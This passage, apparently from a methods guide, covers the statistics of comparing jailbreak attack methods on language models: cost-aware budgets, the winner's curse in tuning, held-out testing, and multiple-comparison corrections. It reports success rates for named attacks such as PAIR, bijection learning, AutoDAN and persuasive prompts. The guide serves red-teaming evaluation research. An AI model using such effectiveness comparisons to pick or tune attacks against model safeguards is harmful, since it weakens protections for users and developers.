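All of this assumes that every query uses the same resources, which is wrong when some methods run auxiliary models. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues note that a budget can be set in money or GPU time. Either works as a common unit if it covers everything a result requires, including the target model's responses, any auxiliary models and the judge.

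Suppose seven methods cost $0.10 per query and the eighth costs $1. A first round of 100 queries each costs $170, of which $100 goes to the expensive method. If the team divides the $170 equally instead, each method gets about $21, which buys 212 queries for a cheap method and 21 for the expensive one. The expensive method's score is then very noisy, so whether it survives the first cut depends largely on luck.

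The right division depends on what the team wants to know. If it wants the highest one-attempt ASR regardless of cost, the survivors should get equal numbers of queries, and the team has to accept that one method will use most of the money. If it wants the method that succeeds most often for a given outlay, it can set a spending limit per request, say $1, and count a request as a success if the method succeeds within that limit. Every result then costs at most $1, and halving works as before with results in place of queries. Cheap methods get more attempts per request, which is fair because the estimand is now success within the spending limit.

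A budget counted in attempts also yields fewer results when the estimand is an any-of-K rate, because each result can take up to K attempts. For an any-of-50 rate, 2,400 attempts may give only 48 results, or six for each of eight methods. Successive halving would then drop four methods after two results each. A team in this position should test fewer methods, choose a smaller K or find a larger budget before deciding how to allocate the queries.

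Some methods also have a fixed cost, such as training an auxiliary model before the first request. A $500 training run adds $5 per request over 100 requests, but only five cents over 10,000. The team should state how many requests it expects to run after the comparison, because the cheapest method for a small test may be expensive for regular use.

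## Why does the winning method's score overstate its strength?

The winning method's measured ASR in a race, halving or full-size comparison is probably higher than its true ASR, even with randomly drawn requests and a perfect judge. A method usually wins through both strength and luck, and the luck won't repeat on new requests. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse.

### How large the bias is

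Suppose a team tries 20 settings of a method, each on its own sample of 100 requests, and every setting has a true success rate of 50%. Each observed rate has a standard error of 5 points and is as likely to be too high as too low. But the team reports the highest of the 20 rates, and the largest of 20 random errors is nearly always positive. It averages 1.87 standard errors, or about 9 points, so the reported rate averages about 59%.

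For m equally good candidates with true rate α and n requests each,

$$E(\text{top score})\approx\alpha+\kappa_m\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_m$ is the average of the largest of m draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.42 for eight, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100, so the first few candidates do most of the damage.

The winner's confidence interval is also unreliable. A setting with 60 or more successes has a Wilson interval entirely above 50%. A single setting has about a 3% chance of scoring that high, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 44%. The winner's "95%" interval therefore contains its true rate of 50% only about 56% of the time. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistical literature, explains that the ordinary formula has its stated coverage for a candidate fixed in advance, but not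 for one chosen because its score was high.

Larger samples reduce the bias slowly. Increasing the requests per setting from 100 to 400 halves it to 4.7 points, and getting it below 1 point would take about 8,700 requests per setting.

Testing every setting on the same requests also reduces the bias, for the same reason that pairing helps. Only the part of the error that differs between settings creates the bias, so if any two settings' results on a request have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Suppose every setting succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of the requests and 0.1 on the other half. Then ρ is 0.64, and the bias falls from 9.3 points to 5.6. The winner's score still depends on how easy the chosen requests are, but the resulting error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

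If one setting is far better than the rest, it wins whether or not it is lucky, and its score has almost no bias. Cases in between follow from a model that Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply to language models that rewrite their own instructions. Suppose the candidates' true rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and each score has its own random error with standard deviation e. The winner's score is then too high by an average of

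$$\kappa_m\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

Suppose the true success rates of 20 settings average 50% with a standard deviation (s) of 5 points, and each measured score has a standard error (e) of 5 points. The winner then scores about 63% but has a true rate of about 57%, so only half of its apparent 13-point lead over a typical setting is real. If s is 20 points and e is still 5, the winner's score overstates its true rate by only 2.3 points.

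On public leaderboards the bias is usually smaller, but so are the gaps between models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated biases of 0.09 to 3.86 points on 14 benchmarks of ordinary model ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimated 0.9 points for the two models tied at the top. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

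### The winner's rate and the procedure's rate

After tuning a method, a team might want to know either of two rates. One is the true rate of the particular setting that won, which matters to a safety team that plans to keep using that setting. The other is the average result of the whole procedure: try 20 settings on 100 requests, keep the best, and run it on new requests. A researcher who will tune the method again for another project needs this second rate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define it as

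$$\theta(B)=E\big[\mu(W,\hat a(B;D))\big].$$

Here D is the set of requests used for tuning, B is the tuning budget, â is the setting that tuning picks, W is a new request, and μ is the probability that the setting succeeds on W. The average is taken over D, the random choices made during tuning, and W.

The top score from tuning overestimates both the winner's true rate and the procedure's rate. In the example with a 5-point spread, the procedure's rate is about 57%. If each tuning run starts from new settings, the winner's true rate varies around that figure with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A large fresh test of one winner measures that winner's rate precisely but leaves the procedure's rate uncertain by about 4 points. Reducing that uncertainty requires several complete tuning runs.

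*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments in general, makes a similar distinction. Someone who chooses once needs to know the bias for the chosen option, while someone who runs many experiments and picks the winner each time needs the average bias. The paper distinguishes both kinds of bias from regret, the gap between the chosen option and the best one available.

### Tuned methods against default ones

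Maple, Kumar and Tapwal point out in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that papers introducing an attack often compare it with a single configuration of each older one. If researchers have tuned their new attack, this comparison favours it in two ways: picking the best of several configurations tends to inflate its score, and the older attacks may score below their best.

Suppose T and C are equally good methods. Each has 20 settings, whose true rates have the same 5-point spread around 50%. T's inventors try all 20 of its settings on the test set and report the best, but they run C at one typical setting. T scores 63% on average and C scores 50%. Half of T's 13-point lead is luck. The other half is a real benefit of tuning, but C would have gained as much from the same tuning. Retesting on fresh requests would remove only the half due to luck. Removing the rest requires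 tuning C too, with as many settings and the same tuning requests.

A significance test doesn't protect against this. Even if all the settings are equally good, a paired test will show T's best setting to be significantly better than C's single one about a fifth of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

A ranking by best scores partly reflects how many settings were tried for each system. Zhang and colleagues simulated this effect with two systems that had identical true performance and were tested on the same 500 questions. System B always reported the best of three candidate settings, while the number of candidates for system A varied. A came out ahead in 48% of simulations with three candidates, 76% with ten and 94% with 50. Its score was too high by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 with 50.

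### Variation across settings

Maple and colleagues propose two additions to the usual ASR. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the average one:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

It is 0 if all settings do equally well and approaches 1 if only a few of many settings work. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

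They measured both for two attack methods, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 requests and small open models.

| Method and target model | Settings | Best | Mean | VSM | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 40% | 0.42 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 52% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7% | 0.86 | 85% |
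| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 3% | 0.84 | 43% |

Bijection learning's success rate depends heavily on its settings. On Mistral 7B, its best setting succeeded five times as often as the average one, and some settings failed on every request. A paper that used bijection learning as a baseline with one arbitrary setting could make the method look almost useless.

VSM depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral 7B, six of the 36 settings share one value of one parameter, and those six average 66%. Testing only those six would have given a VSM of 0.19 instead of 0.80. Adding poor settings that nobody would use raises VSM, so two methods' VSMs are comparable only if the researchers chose both lists of settings by a similar rule. VSM also includes the winner's curse. If 20 equally good settings were each tested on a separate sample of 100 requests, VSM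 would average about 0.16, although its true value is zero.

The union is an any-of-K rate in which each try uses a different setting, while the best setting's ASR counts only one try. For PAIR on Mistral 7B, at least one of three prompt templates worked on 88% of requests, compared with 69% for the best template alone. Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates succeed on different requests, but the gap could also come from having three tries instead of one. Three runs of the best template would succeed on 97% of requests if each run had a 69% chance on every request, but on only 69% if the template always succeeded on the same requests. Since 88% lies between those figures, only a comparison with three runs of the best template could show how much the variety of templates adds.

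Maple and colleagues agree that the best ASR correctly describes the strongest single setting, but they don't accept it as the right measure of what an attacker can do, because an attacker can try several settings. Developers therefore have good reason to look at the union, which counts every request on which some tested setting worked. This doesn't justify ranking methods by their unions, because a method with 36 settings gets four times as many tries as a method with nine. The evidence is limited to two methods and three small models, and they did not test leading commercial models because of the cost.

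### Fresh requests and split samples

The simplest way to avoid the winner's curse is to freeze the winning setting and test it on requests that weren't used to choose it. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to new requests, so the new score is unbiased and ordinary confidence intervals are valid again, however the team chose the winner. The tuning requests can come from a different public test set, as long as none of them reappear in the final one, even lightly reworded.

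Rerunning the winning method on the same requests corrects for lucky responses in the first run, but not for a sample of requests that happened to favor that method. A rerun is therefore enough only if the claim is about those requests alone.

Hu and Tang measured how much a score overstates accuracy when the same questions are used to choose the winner and to score it. In their experiments, a model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, and a program kept whichever version scored best on a small set of questions. The tasks were ordinary classification and maths, but many automated attack methods search for prompts in a similar way. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unused questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual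 estimates were still off by about 6 points.

A team with no spare requests can use half of its requests to choose the winner and half to test it, but this makes both steps less reliable. With 20 settings, a 5-point spread and 100 requests, using 50 requests for each step instead of 100 lowers the winner's true rate from about 57% to 55% and raises the final test's margin of error from 10 points to 14. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) calls the candidate chosen this way a "noisy winner" and develops intervals for the winner that need no splitting. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead add some randomness to the selection and correct for it, which they say picks winners almost as good as the usual rule's.

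Xu and colleagues correct the winner's score by resampling. From 500 tasks they draw about 270 at random with replacement, keeping all models' results on each task together. They find the top model in the resample and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score in the resample. The average difference over thousands of resamples, multiplied by √(270/500), estimates the bias. They draw fewer than 500 tasks because the observed gaps between nearly equal models are partly luck, and a full-size resample would give those gaps too much weight.

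To check this, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It needs no new requests, but it requires the results of every candidate, including the discarded ones. It also assumes a fixed list of candidates, so it doesn't apply to a search that uses earlier results to decide what to try next.

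### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues designed a procedure called SIREN for the end of such a search. The team first freezes a shortlist of candidates and sets aside requests that the search never used. It then splits those requests at random into a scoring half and a held-out half, and repeats the split, ten times in the main experiments. In each split, the scoring half determines a weight for every candidate,

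$$w_k=\frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\tau}},$$

where $S_k$ is candidate k's score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The split's result is the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the held-out half, and SIREN's estimate is the average over all the splits.

The interval comes from a bootstrap that gives each request a random multiplier. A request can be in the scoring half of one split and the held-out half of another, so the bootstrap adds up all of the request's effects on the estimate before applying the multiplier.

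SIREN uses smooth weights instead of picking a single winner because a few requests can change which of two nearly tied candidates wins. In simulations with two close candidates, nominal 95% intervals had coverage as low as 89.8% under the pick-the-winner rule, but between 93.7% and 96.0% with smooth weights. In another simulation, with 500 questions and equally good candidates, an ordinary interval around the top score had 95.7% coverage with one candidate and 49.3% with 50. SIREN's interval had 94.4% coverage with 50 candidates.

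The results on real models need more caution. Zhang and colleagues tuned instructions for 11 open models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, using two tuning programs and four budgets. Compared with a reference value, the top score was too high by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and tuning program, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

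However, the reference was the value of SIREN's own weighted rule, which barely favours the best candidate at τ = 1, the setting used in these experiments. If one of ten candidates has a rate of 60% and the others 50%, the best one gets a weight of about 11%, and the weighted rate is 51%. A team that plans to use the best candidate wants to know the 60% rate. When Zhang and colleagues compared each rule with its own target on new data, the average absolute errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the original gap therefore came from the difference between the rules. The winner's curse was small here because each shortlist had only six or ten candidates and the evaluation used more than 1,100 questions.

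Zhang and colleagues did not test SIREN on jailbreak methods. Its guarantee also treats the finished search and the shortlist as fixed, so the interval leaves out variation from rerunning the tuning. The guarantee does not cover picking a single winner or a search that is still producing new candidates. In a small experiment with repeated tuning, SIREN's weighted rule and the usual tune-and-pick procedure differed by 0.5 points, but the interval ran from about −3 to 2 points, too wide to show that the two are equivalent. For a team that will run one chosen setting, a fresh test of that setting is simpler and directly measures its performance.

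### Two stages, with numbers

The winner of a race or a halving schedule has a biased score for the same reason. Suppose eight methods all have a true rate of 50% and share 2,400 queries under the halving schedule from the previous section. The winner's score over its 700 queries will be about 2 percentage points too high on average. Using only the 400 queries from the last round would not remove the bias, because those queries helped determine the winner. If the two leading methods have true rates of 80% and 75% and the others are far behind, the bias is only about a tenth of a point.

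A race that stops once the leader is far enough ahead also tends to stop when the leader has been lucky. The intervals from a Hoeffding race remain valid for the winner because they cover every method at every check. But after 500 requests they extend 9 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with about 4 for an ordinary interval from a fresh sample of that size.

A two-stage design avoids the bias by choosing the winner on some requests and measuring its success rate on the rest. The table shows the trade-off between choosing well and measuring precisely for a team with 500 requests and 20 settings, whose true success rates have a 5-point spread around 50%. Each setting is tried once on every first-stage request, and the winner is tried once on every second-stage request. The calculation treats the settings' errors as independent, but the settings share requests, so the choice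 would usually be somewhat better than shown.

| Requests for choosing | Requests for the final test | Winner's true rate | Margin of the final test | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 55.4% | ±5 points | 1,450 |
| 100 | 400 | 56.6% | ±5 points | 2,400 |
| 250 | 250 | 57.9% | ±6 points | 5,250 |
| 400 | 100 | 58.4% | ±10 points | 8,100 |
| 500 | none | 58.5% | no unbiased score | 10,000 |

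Choosing on 100 requests instead of all 500 yields a winner whose real strength is about 2 points lower, but the team gets an unbiased score with a reasonable margin of error and uses about a quarter as many attempts. The winner's first-stage score will average 63% and its final score 57%. The team should publish the final score.

To compare T with C, the team tunes both on the same 100 requests, with 20 settings each, and then runs each method's best setting, unchanged, on the other 400. This takes 4,000 attempts for tuning and 800 for the test. Using separate requests for the test keeps the paired comparison valid and makes it only slightly less sensitive. If the methods disagree on 30% of requests, the test can detect a lead of 7.6 points with 80% power, compared with 6.8 points with all 500 requests.

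With only 100 requests in total, the loss of sensitivity is much larger. Splitting them equally between tuning and testing raises the smallest detectable lead from about 15 points to 20. A team with so few requests should tune on requests from another source and keep all 100 for the final test.

The final test stays unbiased only if the team names its finalist beforehand. If the team tests three equally good finalists and publishes the highest score, that score will be about 2 points too high on average, assuming 400 requests and independent errors. The team also needs to correct for multiple claims when it tests several finalists. If it goes back to tuning after a disappointing result, it needs new requests for the next final test, because the first 400 have now influenced the tuning.

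Testing on fresh requests does not correct for a faulty judge. Tuning favours any setting whose responses the judge wrongly marks as successful, and the same judge will make the same mistake on similar responses in the final test. Human labellers therefore still need to check a sample of the final responses.

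## How should claims be corrected when many methods are compared?

Comparing every pair of eight methods takes 28 tests on each target model. If no two methods differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false claim at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^28, or 76%. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a larger benchmark, with 12 methods and 11 target configurations. Comparing every pair on every target would take 726 tests, and about 36 would be significant at the 5% level even if no two methods differed.

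The 76% figure is too high for real pairwise tests, because T's result enters all seven of T's comparisons. For eight equally good methods with bell-shaped errors of equal size, the chance of at least one false claim is about 51%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found the same pattern in a simulation of four equally good models on 400 shared questions. The six pairwise tests produced at least one false claim in 19% of runs, compared with the 26% expected from independent tests. The overlap makes false claims more likely to occur together, but their average number is still 1.4 for 28 tests.

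### Two error rates

Suppose a study runs m tests and makes R claims, of which V are false. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of making any false claim, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of false claims:

$$\mathrm{FWER}=P(V\ge 1),\qquad \mathrm{FDR}=E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when a study claims nothing.

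If one of a study's 20 claims is false, the study counts as a full error under the FWER but as only 5% under the FDR, which averages the share of claims that are false. The FDR is therefore never higher than the FWER. The two are equal when no methods differ, because every claim is then false, and the share is one if the study makes any claims and zero if it makes none.

Controlling the FDR also controls the FWER only when there are no real differences, although Acharya (2014), in *A Complete Review of Controlling the FDR in a Multiple Comparison Problem*, states that it does so automatically. Patra and Jha simulated 20,000 studies, each with 20 outcomes, three of which had real effects. The standard FDR procedure kept the average share of claims that were false near 4%, but 11% of the studies contained a false claim.

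### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction controls the FWER by comparing every p-value with α/m. With 28 tests and α = 0.05, a p-value must be at or below 0.0018 to be significant. The correction works because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the tests' separate error chances, which is also the argument behind the Hoeffding race.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee with looser limits.

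1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit, and claim only the differences that came before it.

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of making any false claim to at most $\alpha$. Suppose $m_0$ of the $m$ null hypotheses are true. Before its first false claim, the procedure can have claimed at most the $m-m_0$ real differences, so the limit at that point is at most $\alpha/m_0$. A false claim therefore requires at least one true null to have a p-value of $\alpha/m_0$ or less, and the chance of that is at most $m_0\times\alpha/m_0=\alpha$.

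Holm's procedure allows every claim that Bonferroni allows and sometimes more. The gain depends on how many differences are real. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which analyses decisions to launch product changes, found that 27.7% of changes passed under Holm's procedure and 23.1% under Bonferroni when the family of tests contained only the measures of success. With a broader family, the advantage shrank to half a percentage point.

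Software often reports adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare directly with 0.05. Under Holm's procedure, comparisons with unequal evidence can get the same adjusted value. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library, compares nine models in all 36 pairs, and three pairs of neighbours in the ranking get an adjusted value of 0.065 even though their evidence was not equally strong. This happens because an adjusted value cannot be lower than an earlier one in the list sorted by raw p-value, so one larger value carries forward to later pairs.

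### Benjamini–Hochberg

Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the FDR in 1995, with a procedure to control it at a chosen level q.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Claim the k differences with the smallest p-values, even if some of the earlier ones exceeded their own limits.

The limits come from estimating the share of claims that are false. If the team claims every difference with a p-value at or below t, true nulls will produce at most mt false claims on average. If k differences pass, the estimated false share is mt/k. The procedure uses the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below q, and solving mt/k = q gives t = kq/m.

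The estimate alone does not prove that the procedure works, because the team chooses t after seeing the data. For independent tests there is a short proof. Take one true null, and let k′ be the number of claims the procedure would make if that null's p-value were zero. The number k′ depends only on the other tests. If the procedure does claim this null, lowering its p-value to zero would not have changed the total, so the total is k′. The false claim therefore happens exactly when the p-value is at or below k′q/m, which has probability k′q/m. When it happens, it makes up 1/k′ of all the claims. Multiplying the two gives q/m, whatever k′ is. Adding up the $m_0$ true nulls gives

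$$\mathrm{FDR}=\frac{m_0}{m}\,q\le q.$$

If half of the methods really differ from the baseline, a nominal 5% procedure has an actual FDR of 2.5%.

### A published column

Nguyen and colleagues' results on Vicuna 7B with the model judge are a useful example because they include a baseline of unchanged requests, which succeeded on 12 of 50. The table compares each method with this baseline, using two-sided z-tests at α = q = 0.05.

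| Method | Successes of 50 | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompts | 50 | below 0.00001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| AutoDAN | 32 | 0.00006 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| Rewriting | 32 | 0.00006 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| Translation | 3 | 0.012 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| In-context examples | 22 | 0.035 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| PAIR | 17 | 0.27 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| GCG | 17 | 0.27 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
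| DeepInception | 16 | 0.37 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, five methods differ significantly from the baseline. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four, and both Bonferroni and Holm keep three.

One of the four is the translation method, which did *worse* than sending the request unchanged. The summary "four of eight methods differ significantly from the baseline" would be correct, but many readers would take it to mean that four methods work.

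If the team cares only about methods that beat the baseline, it should decide beforehand to run one-sided tests. The fourth claim is then in-context examples, whose one-sided p-value of 0.017 is below the limit of 0.025, and translation drops to the bottom of the list.

Fisher's exact test is safer than the z-test with counts this small. It treats the total number of successes as fixed and computes the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The two-sided p-values rise to 0.023 for translation and 0.057 for in-context examples, so only four differences are significant even without correction. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps all four and Bonferroni and Holm keep three, as before. With one-sided Fisher tests, in-context examples have a p-value of 0.028 and just miss the limit. The evidence for that method is unreliable because it depends on which reasonable test the analyst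 picks.

The table also shows that whether a claim passes under Benjamini–Hochberg can depend on the other results in the family. Translation passes because three much stronger results rank above it, which raises its limit to 0.025. If the family contained only the five weaker methods, translation's limit would be 0.01 and it would fail.

Holm's procedure helps more when the eight methods are compared with each other. Of the 28 pairs, 21 differ significantly in z-tests without correction, 19 under either Benjamini–Hochberg or Holm, and 15 under Bonferroni. Holm's limits loosen with every claim, and most of these pairs differ clearly, so the later claims face looser limits than under Bonferroni.

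### What the column cannot settle

The baseline got one response per request, while rewriting got five final responses, from which the judge chose the best. With five independent tries, the baseline's success rate could reach 1 − 0.76^5, or 75%, which is more than rewriting's 64%. That is an upper bound, but rewriting's lead might come entirely from its extra attempts, and no correction for multiple tests addresses this.

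Persuasive prompts also had five tries, but their score of 100% is above even the 75% bound. The model that judged the responses also wrote these prompts, which is a separate problem. Translation had four tries and still scored below the baseline, so unequal budgets cannot explain its poor result.

The published table gives only totals, so these tests treat the methods as if each had its own sample of requests. A paired test could give quite different results. If the three requests on which translation worked were among the baseline's 12, the split would be 9 to 0 and McNemar's test would give p = 0.004, which is significant even after Bonferroni correction. If the successes never overlapped, the split would be 12 to 3 and p would be 0.035, which is not significant even under Benjamini–Hochberg. The claims about persuasive prompts, AutoDAN and rewriting would survive Bonferroni however the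 successes overlapped. The least favourable case for AutoDAN and rewriting is a 32-to-12 split, for which p is about 0.004.

### When the tests share data

All eight comparisons use the same baseline result of 12 successes in 50 responses. If that count is low by chance, every method looks better than it should. Each comparison combines the method's random error with the baseline's, and the two are roughly equal in size. Because all the comparisons share the baseline's error, any two have a correlation of about 0.5. If no method differed from the baseline, eight such tests would produce at least one false claim about 25% of the time, compared with 34% for independent tests.

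Bonferroni and Holm are valid under any dependence, but they are stricter than necessary when tests are correlated. Dunnett's test uses the known correlation between the comparisons. It calculates how far the most extreme of the eight comparisons would typically stray from zero if no method differed from the baseline, and uses the 95th percentile of that distance as its limit. For eight methods and large samples, the limit is 2.65 standard errors, compared with 2.73 for Bonferroni and 1.96 for an uncorrected test. Translation is 2.52 standard errors from the baseline, which is below the limit, so three claims also remain under Dunnett's test.

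Tukey's test does the same for all pairs, using the gap that chance would produce between the highest and lowest results if all the methods were equally good. With eight methods, a difference must exceed 3.03 standard errors to be significant, compared with 3.12 under Bonferroni. Both tests assume that every method's results are equally variable, which isn't true when success rates range from 6% to 100%. Mandujano Reyes recommends Tukey's test only for balanced designs without clusters, and suggests Holm or Bonferroni where an exact guarantee is needed.

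Resampling can learn the correlation from the data. The bootstrap version, called max-T, works as follows.

1. Draw requests with replacement, keeping every method's results on each request together.
2. For each pair of methods, measure how far the resampled difference lies from the observed one, in standard errors.
3. Record the largest of these distances.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 95th percentile of the recorded distances as the limit for every pair.

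If ten candidates are nearly identical variants of one method, comparing each with the baseline is almost the same as repeating one test ten times. Bonferroni still divides the significance level by ten, whereas max-T sets a limit close to that of a single test because the ten differences rise and fall together across resamples. Romano–Wolf refines max-T by recalculating the limit after each round of claims, much as Holm refines Bonferroni.

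In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared eleven ways of handling multiple tests on simulated evaluations in which 3 to 20 systems answered the same questions. Power here means the share of simulations in which the test distinguished the best system from every other. The results for yes/no outcomes include the following:

| Correction | Family-wise error | Power |
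|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg (controls FDR) | 2.5% | 26.0% |

The differences among the top four corrections are tiny, so a team that already uses Holm gains little by switching. Friedman–Nemenyi, an older standard in machine learning that compares average ranks, is a poor choice because it has very little power on yes/no data.

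Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by counting only the ties that are logically possible. If T and C differ, no third method can equal both of them. Once one of 28 pairs differs, at most 21 of the others can be ties, so Shaffer's next limit is 0.05/21, while Holm's is 0.05/27. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more questions and Shaffer for fewer. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer whenever any system has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, because Romano–Wolf's resampling can then produce too many false claims. On Vicuna, translation had three successes and persuasive prompts had no failures, so this exception would apply. It will often apply on well-defended models, where most methods succeed only a few times.

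### Dependence and the false discovery rate

The short proof for Benjamini–Hochberg assumed independence, but the procedure also controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a small p-value for one true null must not make small p-values for other comparisons less likely. One-sided comparisons with a shared baseline meet this condition when the errors are normally distributed, because a low baseline score makes every method look better.

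The existing proof for Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't cover comparisons of all pairs, because their results can move in opposite directions. If method C was lucky, for example, it looks stronger against D, and T looks weaker against C. The procedure still usually works well in practice. In Arawjo's simulations, which tested all pairs, its error rate stayed below 5% when no system differed.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction removes the assumption. It replaces q with

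$$\frac{q}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1m},$$

which keeps the FDR at or below q under any dependence. The divisor is 2.7 for eight tests and 3.9 for 28. On the Vicuna column, translation's limit falls from 0.025 to 0.009, and three claims remain.

Benjamini–Yekutieli loses considerable power. In the simulation by Patra and Jha, it found 1.02 of the three real effects on average, compared with 1.27 for Bonferroni and 1.54 for Benjamini–Hochberg. Since the reason to switch to the FDR is to gain power, it is odd to use a version with less power than Bonferroni. For a few dozen comparisons of jailbreak methods, a team worried about dependence may as well use Holm. Patra and Jha also tested e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values that controls the FDR under any dependence.

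### Which rate for which purpose

A team that screens 200 variants of a method to find 20 worth testing properly can tolerate a few false positives, because the follow-up tests will expose them. Controlling the FDR at 5% or even 10% suits that purpose. Controlling the FWER would discard many useful variants to avoid false positives that each take one extra experiment to catch.

A paper that announces one method as the best makes a single claim that is either right or wrong, so it needs to control the FWER, but not over all 28 pairs. The team can test the leader against each of its seven rivals, one-sided, at 0.05/7. The team would announce the wrong method only if one of the seven inferior methods beat the truly best one at that level, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. On Vicuna, persuasive prompts lead the two runners-up by 50 to 32, with a p-value of about 0.000001, so sampling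 error is not the reason to doubt that result.

Controlling the FWER is also the better choice for a published table where readers will pick out whichever comparison interests them, because FDR control applies to the whole list of claims and does not extend to part of it. For example, if one claim in a list of 20 is false, the proportion of false claims is 5% overall but could be 20% among the five that a reader cares about.

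### What a 5% FDR promises

The FDR is the share of claims that are false, averaged over many studies. In one study with four claims, that share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If no methods differ and the FDR is 5%, then 5% of studies will make claims that are all false, and the other 95% will make no claims.

The FDR is an average that also includes studies that make no claims, whose false share counts as zero. If only one study in five makes any claims, an FDR of 5% is compatible with an average false share of 25% in the studies that do, and those are the studies that get published.

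In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) describe the guarantee correctly. They tested whether each of 100 graded sets of statements predicted a model's preferences, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg separately for each of 16 model configurations. They wrote that they expected at most 5% of the claims for a model to be false "on average". About 95% of the tests passed. With that many real effects, the correction hardly matters, because the limit for the 95th p-value out of 100 is 0.0475, close to the uncorrected 0.05.

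The p-values came from 200 random shuffles per test, too few to reliably show that a p-value is below about 0.005. A Bonferroni correction would have required a threshold of 0.0005. A team that plans a permutation test with a strict correction therefore needs thousands of shuffles.

The guarantee also requires valid p-values. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) planted known effects in test data and measured how many each procedure found. In one comparison, Holm gave nearly the same results as Bonferroni, while Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects at much lower precision. The paper attributes this to Benjamini–Hochberg controlling a weaker error rate. But if a procedure held the FDR at 5%, about 95% of its claims would be correct on average, so a large loss of precision suggests that the standard errors were also too small.

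### Choosing the family

The family is the set of tests that share one error budget. The analyst chooses it, and the choice can determine whether a result is significant. A workable rule is to include every comparison that the team would have reported as a finding if it had been significant. *evalci* follows this rule when it corrects over all 36 pairs, although it highlights only the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows a family of neighbours or a family of all pairs, as long as the analyst declares which one before seeing any p-values.

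A study can reasonably divide its tests into several families when the families answer separate questions. *0%, 45%, or 99%* fixed four families in advance, each with 6 to 24 tests, and applied the Holm correction within each family. Of its 54 contrasts, 24 remained significant. The 5% limit applies to each family, so the chance of at least one false claim in the paper could be as high as 20%. The paper also reports the uncorrected p-values, so readers who prefer to treat all 54 tests as one family can correct them that way.

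In the data from Nguyen and colleagues, the choice of family has little effect on which claims survive correction. Each of the three target models has eight comparisons with the baseline. When each target is its own family, z-tests with the model judge give 12 claims in total under Benjamini–Hochberg and 11 under Holm or Bonferroni. Pooling all 24 comparisons into one family gives the same claims. With Fisher's exact test, pooling removes one claim under Bonferroni and none under the other two procedures.

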